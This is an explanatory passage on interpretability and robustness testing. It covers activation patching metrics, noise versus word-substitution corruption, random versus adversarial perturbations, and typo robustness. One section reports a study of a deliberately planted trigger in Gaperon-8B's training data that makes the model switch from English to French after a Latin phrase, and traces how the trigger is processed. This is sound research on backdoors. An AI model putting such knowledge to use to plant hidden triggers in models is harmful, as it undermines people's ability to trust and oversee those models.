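Recovery is calculated from the output scores for the intact prompt, the corrupted prompt, and the corrupted prompt with the activation restored. High recovery suggests that the restored activation carries the missing information. But recovery percentages can be misleading if the noise damages more than that information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that when GPT-2 XL recalled facts, Gaussian noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing words with other words.

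Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) checked whether this affected their results in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger in its training data that makes it switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. To corrupt the phrase, they first replaced its embeddings with Gaussian noise. In 6 of the 10 cases they inspected, the model then produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English.

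They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, using the embeddings of common words like "the" and "of" instead of noise. With either method, the model assembled the signal in its early layers, carried it at the last position of the prompt and turned it into French mostly in the final MLP. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the recovery percentages agreed to within about three points.

At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with Gaussian noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues think the noise damaged the trigger's positions so badly that later attention heads could not use the restored signal. They say Gaussian noise inflates such estimates, but here it lowered the estimate so much that an early layer looked almost irrelevant.

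The same problem can arise in a robustness test. If strong noise in the activations lowers a classifier's accuracy to chance, the model may have lost the evidence for the label or the ability to produce sensible text at all. Reading its unrestricted output at that noise level, or comparing the noisy activations with the embeddings of ordinary words, would help to distinguish the two. Label scoring hides the problem because it returns a label even when the model would otherwise write HTML tags.

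### From one perturbation to another

A model can be highly accurate under random changes and still fail completely against an attacker. If each text has 50 words and one of them decides the label, a model that needs this word still gets at least 98% of texts right when a program deletes a random word from each, but an attacker who always deletes the deciding word can reduce accuracy to zero.

Running more random tests doesn't rule out harmful edits. If 1,000 random edits of a text cause no error, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all such edits would cause an error. But there are about 3 million ways to replace two letters in a text of 100 letters, so more than 9,000 harmful edits could remain. Ruling them out requires a guarantee, such as random masking can provide, and that guarantee covers only a limited number of changed words.

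Artificial noise can also differ greatly from users' mistakes. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that fills in text in several passes instead of writing from left to right, on maths word problems. It solved 37% of them when characters were swapped at random, but 76.5% when a similar share of the words contained misspellings from a list of people's errors on Wikipedia. The human misspellings left every number intact, which probably explains much of the gap, since a swap that turns 12 into 21 changes the correct answer. Generators that imitate real typing reduce this mismatch, but users also dictate, paste and abbreviate.

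Tolerance of noise inside the model also doesn't imply tolerance of typos. Fornasiere and colleagues left the tokens and their embeddings intact, whereas a typo replaces them. Random noise also partly cancels out, while fragments like "you" and "neg" consistently point to the wrong words. A model might handle internal noise well and typos badly, or the reverse if its training included many typos but no dropout.
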